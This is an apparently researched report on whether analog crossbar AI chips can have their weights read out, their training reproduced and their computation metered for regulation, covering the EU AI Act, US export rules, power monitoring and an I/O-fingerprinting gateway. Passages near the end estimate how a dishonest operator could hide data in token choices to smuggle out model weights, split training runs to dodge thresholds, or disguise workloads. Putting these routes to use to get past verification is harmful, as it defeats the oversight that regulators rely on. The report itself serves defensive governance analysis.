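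A readout could create a digital copy, but it might miss the finest tiles. Li and colleagues found that γ, the scale factor from one tile to the next, works best near 1 divided by the number of levels. With four levels, the fifth tile counts for only 1/256 as much as the first. HERMES can read a single device's value to a resolution of about 80 steps. If a Verifier read the tiles that coarsely, an error of one step in the first tile would be larger than the most that the fifth and later tiles could contribute together.

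### Mixed-precision training

Mixed-precision training does the large multiplications on the crossbar and calculates the weight updates digitally. The accumulator in the LoRA method comes from this approach. Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues tested the approach with real PCM devices in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (2020). They trained a network of 198,760 weights to recognize handwritten digits, using two devices per weight. It scored 97.73%, compared with 98.30% for digital training. In a simulation that sent every update straight to the devices, without an accumulator, the score was at most 83%.

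The accumulator holds only pending changes to the weights, but an inspector could easily mistake it for a digital copy of the model because it needs as much high-precision memory as one. In this experiment, one pulse represented a weight change of about 0.096, so a weight of 0.7 might have an accumulator value of 0.03. Fully digital mixed-precision training, by contrast, keeps the weights themselves in digital memory.

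A log of every pulse looks practical for a network this small. In a design study for the same network, Nandakumar and colleagues estimated that the chip would program one device for every two training images. The experiment used 60,000 images 30 times each, which at that rate makes about 900,000 pulses. At four bytes each, they would take up 3.6 megabytes, and the log would also need to include the refreshes that reset devices when they reach the top of their range.

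Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, extended the method to language models with up to 123.6 million weights. They simulated electrochemical devices instead of RRAM or PCM. Their digital circuits calculate a whole number of pulses for every weight, so a chip could log these numbers in the same way. Networks trained on physical devices are much smaller. The largest in their survey, which covered networks stored entirely on analog arrays, had about 205,000 weights.

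Their method also shows how reconstructing weights from a log can fail. The chip never measures what a pulse did, because later training tends to correct the mistakes. Suppose two pulses should each add one step but actually add 1.5. The weight is now one step too high, so training removes one step with a downward pulse. The weight is then two steps above its starting point, as intended, but the log adds up to only one. The reconstruction would be wrong because training had corrected the chip's errors, and it might perform worse than the network on the chip.

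Laboratory experiments often leave a better record of the weights than a finished product would. Renaudineau and colleagues trained two-layer networks by reading every device at each step and doing the multiplications in software, which gave them a complete series of readouts. A chip built to save energy would avoid this, so a regulator who wanted such readouts would have to require them.

### What would it mean to rerun the training?

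On GPUs, an honest rerun of a training segment differs only slightly from the original, and Shavit's protocol allows for this. In a crossbar that learns from random pulses, the updates themselves are random.

The ten-slot update moves a weight by one step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95 steps. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the weight has moved about 100 steps, give or take 9.5. A rerun has its own randomness, so the two results typically differ by 13 steps, or 13% of the movement. If half the updates go up and half go down, the intended movement is zero, but the results still differ by 13 steps. For that weight, the rerun provides almost no evidence of what the training did. This calculation also understates the difference between runs, because it ignores how early differences alter later updates.

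Results vary between physical training runs. Renaudineau and colleagues trained a single-layer network five times to tell apart four species of bear, and its accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.7%. Their two-layer networks were more consistent, averaging 90.0% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They compared only accuracies, and networks with similar accuracies can have different weights. In *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) count reproducibility as an advantage of digital training, because some systems that learn in hardware are harder to replicate.

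A Verifier could replace the exact rerun with a statistical one. Trusted chips would repeat the segment many times, and the Verifier would check whether the declared result fell within the normal spread. This would catch a transcript that was badly wrong, but it would also make forgery easier, since any false training data that led to a result within the spread would pass.

The Verifier could also check the updates directly. The chip would log the inputs and errors for each example, along with the seed of the random-number generator that produces the pulses. The Verifier could then work out which devices should have received pulses and compare this with the change between two readouts. For the 512 by 512 array, the log would grow by 1,024 numbers per example. After 256 examples, it would contain as many numbers as the array has weights, so the chip might record only short periods chosen at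 random.

Even a perfect pulse log isn't enough to predict how each device will respond. Among 1,268 devices that Renaudineau and colleagues tested, most lost conductance steadily as pulses arrived, but some hardly followed this trend and a few gained conductance. The Verifier could therefore test whether the array as a whole changed as expected, but not whether every weight did.

### Do the weights die with the hardware?

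Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper, *The forward-forward algorithm*. On ordinary computers, the same weights run on any copy of the hardware, so what a model has learned can survive the loss of the machine. Hinton considered systems that learn to exploit the unknown quirks of one particular device. Their learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*), so the knowledge is lost when the device fails. *Mortal Computation* (2023) develops the idea into a general account of systems whose software can't be separated from their hardware.

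This applies only partly to crossbars. If it applied fully, the numbers in a readout would mean nothing away from the chip, and the readout would be of little use to a Verifier. Momeni and colleagues call crossbars "isomorphic" because each operation corresponds to one in a digital network, and contrast them with physical systems that learn by whatever transformation their materials happen to perform. A conductance on a crossbar represents a weight in a known formula, even if the formula isn't exact.

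Renaudineau and colleagues also copied a trained network by rounding the final weights from one of their training runs to six levels and writing them to devices by program-and-verify. The network scored 90.62% before rounding, 89.71% after rounding in software and 90.07% on the devices, so the copy was only about half a point less accurate. After 25 hours of repeated reading, the copy had lost nearly three points, while the original stayed within about half a point of its starting accuracy.

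This is weaker evidence against mortality than it seems, because software did the multiplications during training. The network could adapt to the way its devices responded to pulses, but not to uneven ADCs or voltage losses along the wires. A network trained entirely on the chip could come to rely on those too, and its weights might work less well on other chips. Huang and colleagues create this effect on purpose to protect against theft, by adjusting a network to one chip's ADC errors.

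Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea has two interpretations. A computation could be mortal only because outsiders don't know all the details of the hardware, or because it depends on processes that go beyond ordinary digital computation. The first interpretation fits crossbars better. Filippeschi and colleagues predicted their array's outputs more accurately once they had modeled the interference between its wires, so careful measurement can recover some of what a plain readout misses. A Verifier who wanted to test such a model away from its chip would need those measurements as well as the weights. Mortality doesn't prevent a Verifier from comparing two readouts of the same chip, because the comparison doesn't require transferring the model.

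### Can analog weights be frozen and audited?

Kashif and colleagues argue more broadly that laws such as the EU AI Act are written as if weights stay fixed and can be inspected, while neuromorphic chips keep learning as they run. They call the resulting weight updates "inherently difficult to record, freeze, or reproduce", and conclude that audits and certification become obsolete.

Their main examples, Intel's Loihi and IBM's NorthPole, are not memristor crossbars. Loihi is a digital chip that can change its weights during use. NorthPole keeps its weights in SRAM, and in the benchmark they cite, it ran a language model with fixed 4-bit weights. NorthPole supports their separate argument that counting operations is a poor way to regulate such chips, but it isn't an example of a chip whose weights are hard to inspect.

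Researchers can record a crossbar's weights, at least in the laboratory. Nandakumar and colleagues read their trained PCM array repeatedly for over a month, and the accuracy calculated from the readouts fell by only 0.3 points. Freezing the weights is also fairly easy on a chip that only runs a trained model, because the owner can stop sending programming pulses. The weights still drift, but in one of Renaudineau and colleagues' tests, 90.7% of 3,456 RRAM devices with starting values between 16 and 100 µS had moved by less than 3 µS after 90 days.

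The claim about reproduction is much stronger for crossbars that learn from random pulses, because neither a rerun nor a pulse log recovers the exact weights. If a chip keeps learning after an inspection, the readout also soon goes out of date. Regulators could require such a chip to stop learning between inspections, or require a new snapshot of its weights after a set number of updates. Kashif and colleagues suggest a similar control, which slows down or isolates a chip if its Weight-Change Ratio passes a set limit.

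## Can the amount of computation on an analog chip be measured and logged?

The digital circuits that control a crossbar could count its multiplications exactly, without reading any weights. Comparing that count with a GPU's is harder, because it requires agreement on how precise an analog multiplication is. The comparison matters for rules based on total computation, such as the EU's threshold for the most capable AI models. No crossbar appears to have such a counter yet, so the counting methods below are inferences from published circuits.

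### What counts as an operation?

An MVM on one of HERMES's 256 by 256 arrays is equivalent to 65,536 multiplications plus the additions that sum them. Each of the 256 outputs is a sum of 256 products, which takes 255 additions, so the total is 130,816 operations. Chip makers usually count one addition for every multiplication, which gives 131,072. The array does them all in one step, which takes 520 ns in its more precise mode and about 133 ns in a faster one.

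A meter for a crossbar has to count events at the edge of the array, where the circuits are digital. The array contains only currents, so there are no instructions to count as there are on a GPU.

| Event | Number in one full MVM on HERMES | Weakness as a measure |
|---|---|---|
| MVM started | 1 | Treats a half-empty array as full |
| Input pulse | Up to 256 | An input of zero sends no pulse |
| ADC result | 512 (each of the 256 ADCs gives one for positive current and one for negative) | Doesn't show how many inputs took part |

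Counting MVMs seems the best choice, because the control logic has to start every one. One counter per array is enough. Even at 1.9 million MVMs a second, a 48-bit counter would take more than four years to fill.

The count overstates the work when a matrix doesn't fill its array. Le Gallo and colleagues split an image-recognition matrix into pieces of 252 by 224, which use 56,448 of the 65,536 positions on each core, so counting full arrays would give a figure 16% too high. The overstatement is much larger if a chip spreads each weight over several arrays for extra precision. One of Li and colleagues' training simulations uses eight tiles per matrix, so the hardware does eight times as many multiplications as the model needs. A rule has to specify whether it counts the multiplications the hardware does or those the model needs.

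When a model is trained on a crossbar, every example requires a forward MVM, a backward MVM and an update, each equivalent to about 131,072 operations. The update sends pulses into the array and needs no ADC, so a meter that counted only ADC results would miss a third of the operations.

The signal that starts the array should also advance the counter. Otherwise, the Prover could run the array without adding to the signed count. Energy use provides a rough check on the count. From Le Gallo and colleagues' measurements, an MVM in the more precise mode takes about 53 billionths of a joule, so a trillion of them should take about 53,000 joules. If the chip used twice that, the Verifier should ask why. The digital circuits beside the arrays, which handle operations such as attention, would need their own counters.

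### Why the count needs a precision

GPUs can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an operation count is hard to interpret without a bit length. HERMES has no single bit length, because its inputs and outputs are 8-bit numbers but its weights are accurate to only 3 or 4 bits.

If 20,000 HERMES chips ran at full speed for a year in the more precise mode, they would perform about 10^25 operations. One way to convert this to 16-bit GPU operations is to multiply the count by the bit length of each operation and divide by 16. The year's work is then equivalent to 5 × 10^24 16-bit operations if each operation counts as 8-bit, or 2.5 × 10^24 if each counts as 4-bit. If a rule set its limit at 10^25, the chips would reach it after about one year by the unconverted count, two years by the 8-bit count, or four years by the 4-bit count.

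Weighting each MVM by the bit length of its input also makes counts comparable between chip designs. Some crossbars feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time and add up the results digitally, so they perform eight MVMs on 1-bit inputs where HERMES performs one on an 8-bit input. The weighted total is eight for both designs.

### How US export controls measure a chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) scored chips by multiplying their operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of those operations. For analog units, including those that use memristors, it set the bit length at 8, whatever their real accuracy. The rule controlled chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. HERMES performs up to 63.1 trillion operations a second in its faster mode, so it would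 have scored 505, about a tenth of the limit.

The instructions for counting operations were less clear. An output based on N inputs counted as 2N − 1 operations, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. For one HERMES output, N = 256 gives 511 operations, the total of its 256 multiplications and 255 additions. But if N includes both the 256 weights and the 256 incoming signals, the count is 1,023, which would have doubled the chip's score.

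A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these paragraphs, including the one on analog units, as part of an effort to simplify the calculation. The version in the Federal Register (2025) covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

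MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if it has at least 5.92 units of TPP per square millimeter of its most advanced circuits.

A note to the rule lists in-memory processors among the chips it can cover. SRAM chips that compute digitally clearly qualify, but it is unclear whether analog crossbars do. On one reading, a crossbar is not a digital processing unit, so only the small digital circuits beside it count. On another, those circuits are enough for the rule to cover the chip, and the formula then adds up all the chip's processing units, including the analog ones. Conductances have no bit length, but the inputs are 8 bits long, so HERMES would again score 505. A chip with ten times as many cores as HERMES would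 exceed 4,800 on the second reading and probably fall far below it on the first.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still relies on this definition of TPP. Since January 2026, the Bureau has considered chip exports to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. (DRAM is the separate memory from which a GPU fetches its weights.) Nvidia's H200 GPU meets both conditions. The bandwidth limit would hardly restrict a crossbar, which keeps its weights in place.

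Applicants must also report the chip's peak power use, and an independent American laboratory must confirm its TPP before export. A laboratory testing an analog chip would have to decide what precision to assign it. Another 2026 amendment in the Federal Register moved a deadline for chip designers from April to December but did not change the TPP formula.

### The EU's training threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act defines these as operations involving floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form similar to scientific notation. Under a literal reading, a crossbar performs none, and neither does a GPU that calculates with whole numbers. A regulator would presumably want to count equivalent operations, but the definition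 doesn't specify their precision. The European Commission has some flexibility when it designates other models, because Annex XIII of the Act also accepts cost, time and energy use as indicators of how much computation went into training.

Generating text can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Recital 111 of the Act counts computation for activities intended to improve a model before deployment, and lists synthetic data generation as an example. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but text that a model generates for its own training appears to fit the description.

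This matters for crossbars because they suit text generation better than any other part of the process. A developer could generate the answers on analog chips and adjust the weights on GPUs. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the model generates four answers of similar length for each one it learns from, generation accounts for 8 of every 14 operations. If the analog cluster reported no floating-point operations, the count would omit more than half of the total.

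Enforcing the threshold also depends on developers' honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. (The United States revoked its reporting order in January 2025.) A developer can also stay below a threshold by splitting up the work. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Even a perfect meter on each chip would not reveal this unless somebody added up the readings across companies and sites.

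### Meters and other ways to monitor computation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. It rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D and compares three designs.

The first design places thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the block stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, although protecting the blocks against side-channel attacks could make them larger. The second design uses a FlexHEG's guarantee processor instead of these blocks.

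The third option reuses counters that GPUs already have. The H100 records floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power use. This option is the cheapest, but it is also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia built the counters to find faults and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

On a crossbar, the existing types of counter for traffic and power would still work, but those for floating-point operations and instructions would not record any of the arrays' computation. The security blocks could work if they controlled the circuits that start each matrix-vector multiplication. Leading chip makers would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and enough of the new chips would be in use about four years after that.

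Workload classifiers are meant to recognize AI training from how a cluster behaves. They have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Another proposed sign is the share of instructions that are multiply-and-add.

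Some of these signs would disappear on a crossbar, because it doesn't fetch weights from memory or execute multiplications as instructions. But a log of programming pulses, like the one suggested for detecting changes after loading, might distinguish training from ordinary use better than anything available on a GPU. The classifier would still need examples from real analog clusters.

| Mechanism | Rating | Does it depend on digital arithmetic? |
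|---|---|---|
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Yes, if it counts floating-point operations or instructions |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | Partly, because some of its signs come from digital processors |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI | No, but converting power into operations depends on the chip |
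| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | No, they record chip-hours |

The ratings are for digital hardware, and the last column is an inference. Billing records give chip-hours, so an inspector would still need to know how fast each type of chip works to calculate the amount of computation.

### What a power meter would show

Data centers already have electricity meters, and large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. BLOOM's training drew about 150 kilowatts on average. But a power reading alone can't distinguish AI from a climate simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study reports how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

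An inspector who estimates operations from power use has to assume a type of chip, because chips differ in how many operations they perform per joule. Le Gallo and colleagues measured HERMES at 2.48 trillion operations per joule in its more precise mode and 9.76 trillion in its faster one, with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Nvidia's ratings for 8-bit work come to about 2.8 trillion operations per joule for the H200 and 4.5 trillion for the newer B200. The table shows how long chips drawing one megawatt in total would take to perform 10^25 operations at full speed.

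| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, 8-bit | 2.8 | 41 |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit | 4.5 | 26 |
| HERMES, more precise mode | 2.5 | 47 |
| HERMES, faster mode | 9.8 | 12 |
| Projected analog chip, 40 times an A100 | 62 | 1.9 |
| Projected analog chip, 140 times an A100 | 218 | 0.5 |

If the inspector assumed H200s but the site held HERMES chips, the estimate would be 14% too high for the more precise mode and too low by a factor of 3.5 for the faster one. The comparison favors HERMES because Nvidia's power ratings cover the whole GPU module, including its memory, and because HERMES is treated as an 8-bit chip despite its less accurate weights. For 4-bit work, the B200's rating rises to about 9 trillion operations per joule, nearly the same as HERMES in its faster mode.

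A power-based estimate would therefore be only moderately wrong for an analog chip like HERMES. The last two rows use projections that Karfakis and Gupta cite, and assume that those projections apply to 8-bit work. If designers achieved that efficiency, the estimate would be far too low, and a site that looked too small to matter could do in two days what the inspector expected to take six weeks. Inspectors would need to know which chips a site contains before they could interpret its electricity use.

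### Recording what enters and leaves the data center

Another approach ignores the chips and records the traffic on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, describes a gateway device that would do this for a whole cluster. Data travels in packets, and the gateway handles them as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's address information that the Prover could use to hide a message.
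2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the Verifier. The Prover stores the contents.
4. Months later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes. The Prover sends the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks that they reproduce the hashes and reruns the work.

The first step needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device then compares the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If one side picks 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Both sides can watch what the device does through optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber without processing it, so the design doesn't need a processor that both of them trust.

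The Verifier can check a small sample of the records. If the Prover has misreported 0.1% of them, 3,200 randomly chosen hashes have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record. Storage is also affordable. Under pessimistic assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs generating 200 million tokens a second would produce about 1.26 billion gigabytes of traffic a year. Hard drives to store it would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost, and more efficient packaging could greatly reduce the volume of data.

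The recording doesn't depend on how a chip stores its weights, because the ADCs and digital circuits turn each answer into bits before it reaches the gateway. Hashing the stored copy of those bits will always reproduce the same hash. The gateway would also record incoming model files. For a model trained elsewhere, this gives the Verifier a hash of the digital weights before any crossbar receives them, although it doesn't show which chips they went to.

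The rerun in the last step is more sensitive to the hardware. Because the checker has to tolerate small differences between GPUs, a Prover can hide information by choosing between equally acceptable tokens. The proposal estimates that a Prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1,000-gigabyte model in under three days. The proposal suggests making the calculations exactly repeatable, which is already possible on GPUs under fixed conditions.

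That remedy doesn't work for a crossbar, because its noise changes from one run to the next. The checker would have to tolerate more variation in the output, which would let the Prover hide more data there. If the Prover could choose freely between two tokens half the time, it could hide an average of 0.5 bits per token. At the same output rate, it could smuggle out the model in about 11 hours.

The gateway exists only as a design and a small software simulation. It assumes that inspectors can rule out every other way for data to leave the building, including radio signals and the power lines. The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, so it would not detect a training run whose results stayed inside.

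Counters on the arrays could help fill that gap. In an ordinary language model, every token passes once through each array that holds part of the model. If the traffic records show that a cluster read and wrote a billion tokens with Phi-4, each of those arrays should have performed about a billion MVMs. A much higher count would point to undeclared work, and so would activity on arrays that were supposed to be empty. The counts would not match exactly, because software often reuses earlier results for repeated prompts, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its arrays for each token. But the comparison doesn't require reading out the weights or agreeing on a precision, because the expected and recorded figures are both numbers of MVMs on the same chip.

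## How close are analog crossbars to running frontier models?

Analog crossbars are a long way from running frontier models. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes building chips around a single fixed model, takes a trillion weights as the size of a current frontier model. Among the recent chips that Narayanan and colleagues compare, the largest memristor chip holds about 9 million weights and the largest flash chip about 80 million. No one appears to have publicly reported training a frontier model on analog crossbars or using them to serve one to many users. The gap could narrow quickly, though, because the flash prototype that Narayanan and colleagues built for IBM and Micron stores weights about 170 times as densely as HERMES.

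### The largest chips so far

Two American companies, TetraMem and Mythic, are trying to sell analog chips. TetraMem uses RRAM and Mythic uses flash. The table compares their chips with the main research chips. Its last column shows how many of each chip would be needed to hold a trillion weights.

| Chip | Memory | Weights | Precision | Status | Chips for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
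| HERMES, 2022 | PCM | 4.2 million | 3 to 4 effective bits | Measured | 238,000 |
| IBM speech-recognition chip, 2023 | PCM | 8.9 million | 7.4% error in its multiplications | Measured | 112,000 |
| IBM and Micron prototype, November 2026 | Flash, in stacked layers | 25 million | 3 to 4 effective bits | Measured | 39,700 |
| TetraMem MLX300, October 2026 | RRAM | Up to 64 million | 4 bits, according to TetraMem | Taped out | 15,600 |
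| Video-analysis chip by Mythic's founders, 2022 | Flash | 80 million | Not specified | Measured | 12,500 |
| 16-chip cluster, November 2026 | Flash | Not reported | Errors of about 15% of each weight | Measured on part of the calculation | Unknown |

Taping out a chip means sending its finished design to the factory, so the MLX300's capacity is a design figure. Its efficiency of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule is also a design figure, which *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) lists as a target. According to RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*, the company intends the chip for audio, vision and small language models, and it needs no external memory for the weights.

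TetraMem's previous chip, the MLX200, is further along. TetraMem announced that the first manufactured chips had passed initial tests, and planned to send out evaluation kits in the second half of 2026. The chip is meant for uses such as wearable devices and voice processing. In an announcement carried by 01net, TetraMem describes its analog processors as already in commercial production, though the plan for evaluation kits suggests an earlier stage. Outsiders have seen only tiny networks running on TetraMem's hardware. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, describes a joint test chip that ran a network of about 36,000 weights efficiently but slowly.

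Mythic is probably closer to ordinary sales. Mythic (2025) said in its December funding announcement that its chips were in production and that carmakers and defense companies had validated them. It also said the chips could run trillion-weight language models in data centers, but it named no data center that uses them.

Capacity has not grown steadily. The 2022 flash chip holds more weights than the MLX300 is designed to hold four years later.

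### Why a trillion weights need so many chips

A HERMES chip holds 4,194,304 weights, so a trillion-weight model would need about 238,000 chips. They would cover 34 square meters and contain 3.9 billion ADCs. At 4 bits per weight, the same model would take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of four Nvidia H200 GPUs. The counts in the table leave out spare devices, and using more devices per weight to gain precision would require even more chips.

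A few crossbars might be able to run the whole model by loading one part of it after another. Chen and colleagues describe SRAM-based analog chips that do this with language models. This approach would suit a Verifier, because an exact digital copy of the model would always be stored beside the arrays.

Memristors take too long to write for this. HERMES can send programming pulses to only 32 wires at once, so Le Gallo and colleagues needed eight 125-nanosecond pulses to cover a diagonal of 256 devices, followed by a 768-nanosecond measurement. With 256 diagonals, positive and negative devices, and up to 30 rounds of correction, writing one core could take

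256 × 2 × 30 × (8 × 125 + 768) ns ≈ 27 milliseconds

The core could do about 52,000 multiplications in that time. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded, since every chip could load its share at the same time. But the delay means a memristor system needs enough devices to hold the whole model at once.

### Language models on a 16-chip flash cluster

Feng and colleagues came closest to a real test on large language models with a cluster they built from 16 flash-based chips. The chips did the multiplications that use fixed weights, and digital hardware did everything else. Feng and colleagues caution that their diagram of the cluster is not evidence that a complete model runs on the chips.

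They also don't report how many weights each chip holds. The fixed matrices of an 8-billion-weight model contain about 7 billion weights. To hold them all, each chip would have to store over 400 million, more than five times the capacity of any chip in the table. The cluster may therefore have held only part of the larger models at a time.

Analog errors cut Llama-3-8B's score on a test of school mathematics from 74.8% to 51.2%. Like most language models, Llama writes from left to right, so a wrong word can affect every word after it. Feng and colleagues compared it with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills in the most probable words first. LLaDA's score fell only from 70.2% to 62.8% when it took 256 steps to write each answer.

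With 512 steps, LLaDA scored 71.2% on the cluster and 74.1% digitally. The extra steps doubled the time per answer, from 2.8 to 5.6 seconds, and doubled the energy. Developers might therefore adapt to analog hardware by choosing a different kind of model, but they would lose some of the energy savings that made the hardware attractive.

### What limits growth?

**The converters take up more room than the memory.** In the IBM and Micron prototype, the flash devices occupy about 0.25 square millimeters, while the analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) and other circuits need an estimated 5 square millimeters. Making the devices smaller would barely shrink such a chip. Mythic's first-generation chips each have nearly 20,000 ADCs, according to *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall*, a page by its investor DCVC.

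Narayanan and colleagues get around this by stacking 48 layers of memory above one set of converters. The chip stores far more than HERMES, but only one layer in each array can multiply at a time. A multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds, so using all 48 layers takes at least 17 microseconds. Each weight can then take part in at most 58,000 multiplications a second, compared with 7.5 million on HERMES in its faster mode.

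**Attention needs values that keep changing.** For every token it processes, a language model stores new numbers in its KV cache, and it consults them for each later token. A crossbar could do these multiplications too, but it would have to write the new numbers first. HERMES programs its devices along diagonals, and a row of 256 cells crosses all 256 of them. Writing one row could therefore take

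256 × 30 × (125 + 768) ns ≈ 7 milliseconds

which is about 13,000 times as long as a multiplication. Flash is even less suitable, because the IBM and Micron prototype has to erase a whole block before it can program the devices in it one by one.

Noise is also a problem. *Selective KV Cache Protection* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated nine language models with the KV cache on analog arrays, using errors measured on real chips. Average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 11.06 to 33.91. It fell to 11.95 when the cache entries for the first 8 tokens and the most recent 120 were kept in digital memory. This hybrid still leaves all the trained weights on analog arrays, so it would not make them easier to verify.

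**Devices wear out when a chip rewrites them.** The announcement carried by 01net reports that a laboratory RRAM device survived over a billion switching cycles. Suppose a cache has room for 8,000 tokens and the model processes 100 tokens a second, overwriting the oldest entries. Each device then gets a new value every 80 seconds. If each write takes 30 pulses, a device rated for a billion pulses would last about 85 years, while one rated for a million would last a month. Endurance is a serious constraint for weaker devices that hold the cache, but it matters little for weights that rarely change.

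**Large models are hard to divide between analog and digital hardware.** Some layers tolerate analog errors better than others, so engineers must choose which ones to keep digital. *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) puts the number of possible divisions for a 70-billion-weight model at 2^80, or about 10^24. Drift can make a good division unsuitable within hours.

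### Analog chips that solve equations

Some analog chips in the news do a different job. Anatrix's AX100, for example, solves matrix equations in one step. The Chinese company taped out the chip in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026).

A crossbar that runs a neural network calculates outputs from a matrix and inputs. The AX100 instead starts with the matrix and the outputs, and finds the inputs that would produce them. For the equations 2a + b = 5 and a + 3b = 10, a multiplying crossbar given a = 1 and b = 3 would return 5 and 10, while an equation solver is given 5 and 10 and its circuit settles at a = 1 and b = 3.

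Anatrix says the chip solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds, and that its method cut the computation needed to update two AI models by 92% and 56%. These are the company's own results. The chip appears to help calculate changes to a model's weights but not to store the model. If so, a Verifier could still hash the weights in ordinary digital memory. A regulator who counts training computation would have more reason than the Verifier to take an interest in the chip.

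### The case for rapid change

The IBM and Micron prototype is the best reason to expect fast progress. At its density of 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, a chip of about 210 square millimeters could hold a billion weights, and a thousand such chips could hold a trillion. That size is not unusual, since HERMES already measures 144 square millimeters. However, nobody has built such a chip yet, and the density figure is based on the estimated area of the necessary circuits, which is considerably smaller than the actual test chip.

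Energy is the main commercial incentive. The table compares efficiency for multiplications alone, except that Nvidia's rating covers the whole GPU module.

| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron prototype | 4.2 | Measured |
| Flash chip by Mythic's founders, 2022 | 5.2 | Published result |
| HERMES, faster mode | 9.8 | Measured |
| IBM speech-recognition chip | 20 | Published result |
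| TetraMem MLX300 | 50 to 80 | Design target |
| Mythic's current architecture | 120 | Company claim |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit | 9 | Nvidia's rating |

The targets and claims are several times higher than any result from a tested chip in the table. Mythic also says its chips can produce up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs on trillion-weight models, but the figure comes from internal benchmarks.

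The analog chip startup Mythic raised $125 million in December 2025 from backers including Honda and Lockheed Martin, bringing its total to over $175 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025). Micron and SK hynix, two of the largest memory makers, have both worked on analog test chips. Narayanan and colleagues see an opening for analog chips in data centers, where operators have begun to use specialized chips for the fixed-weight layers of language models and keep ordinary memory for the KV cache.

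### The case against

Energy savings on multiplication don't carry over to the whole system. In an interview with Harold (2026), for *Mythic and Videantis*, Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, put matrix multiplication at 95% of the problem and said that analog chips can't do the rest. Mythic has therefore formed a partnership with Videantis, a maker of digital processors. If the energy divides in the same proportions, making the analog part 100 times as efficient would make the whole system only 17 times as efficient:

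1 / (0.95/100 + 0.05) ≈ 17

Digital chips are already on sale and are also improving, so an analog chip that arrives in 2029 will have to beat the digital chips of that year. Nvidia says a rack of its new Groq inference chips is in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

Training on analog crossbars is further off than running a finished model. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes analog chips as well suited to fixed weights, but describes training as harder because it is more sensitive to numerical errors and drift. It suggests, as one option, keeping full pretraining on conventional accelerators and using analog chips to run models or do limited fine-tuning. Under that option, a frontier model on crossbars would still start as a digital file.

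Inspectors are likely to meet analog chips first in small devices. *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) reports that the RRAM board Weebit Nano was demonstrating in November 2026 was still for AI researchers. Moderately large models could run on analog chips well before frontier models do. Phi-4's 14 billion weights would fit on 219 MLX300 chips, or on 14 chips that each held a billion weights, which IBM and Micron's density would allow. A rule that covers models of that size could run into the readout problem years before a rule that covers only the largest models.
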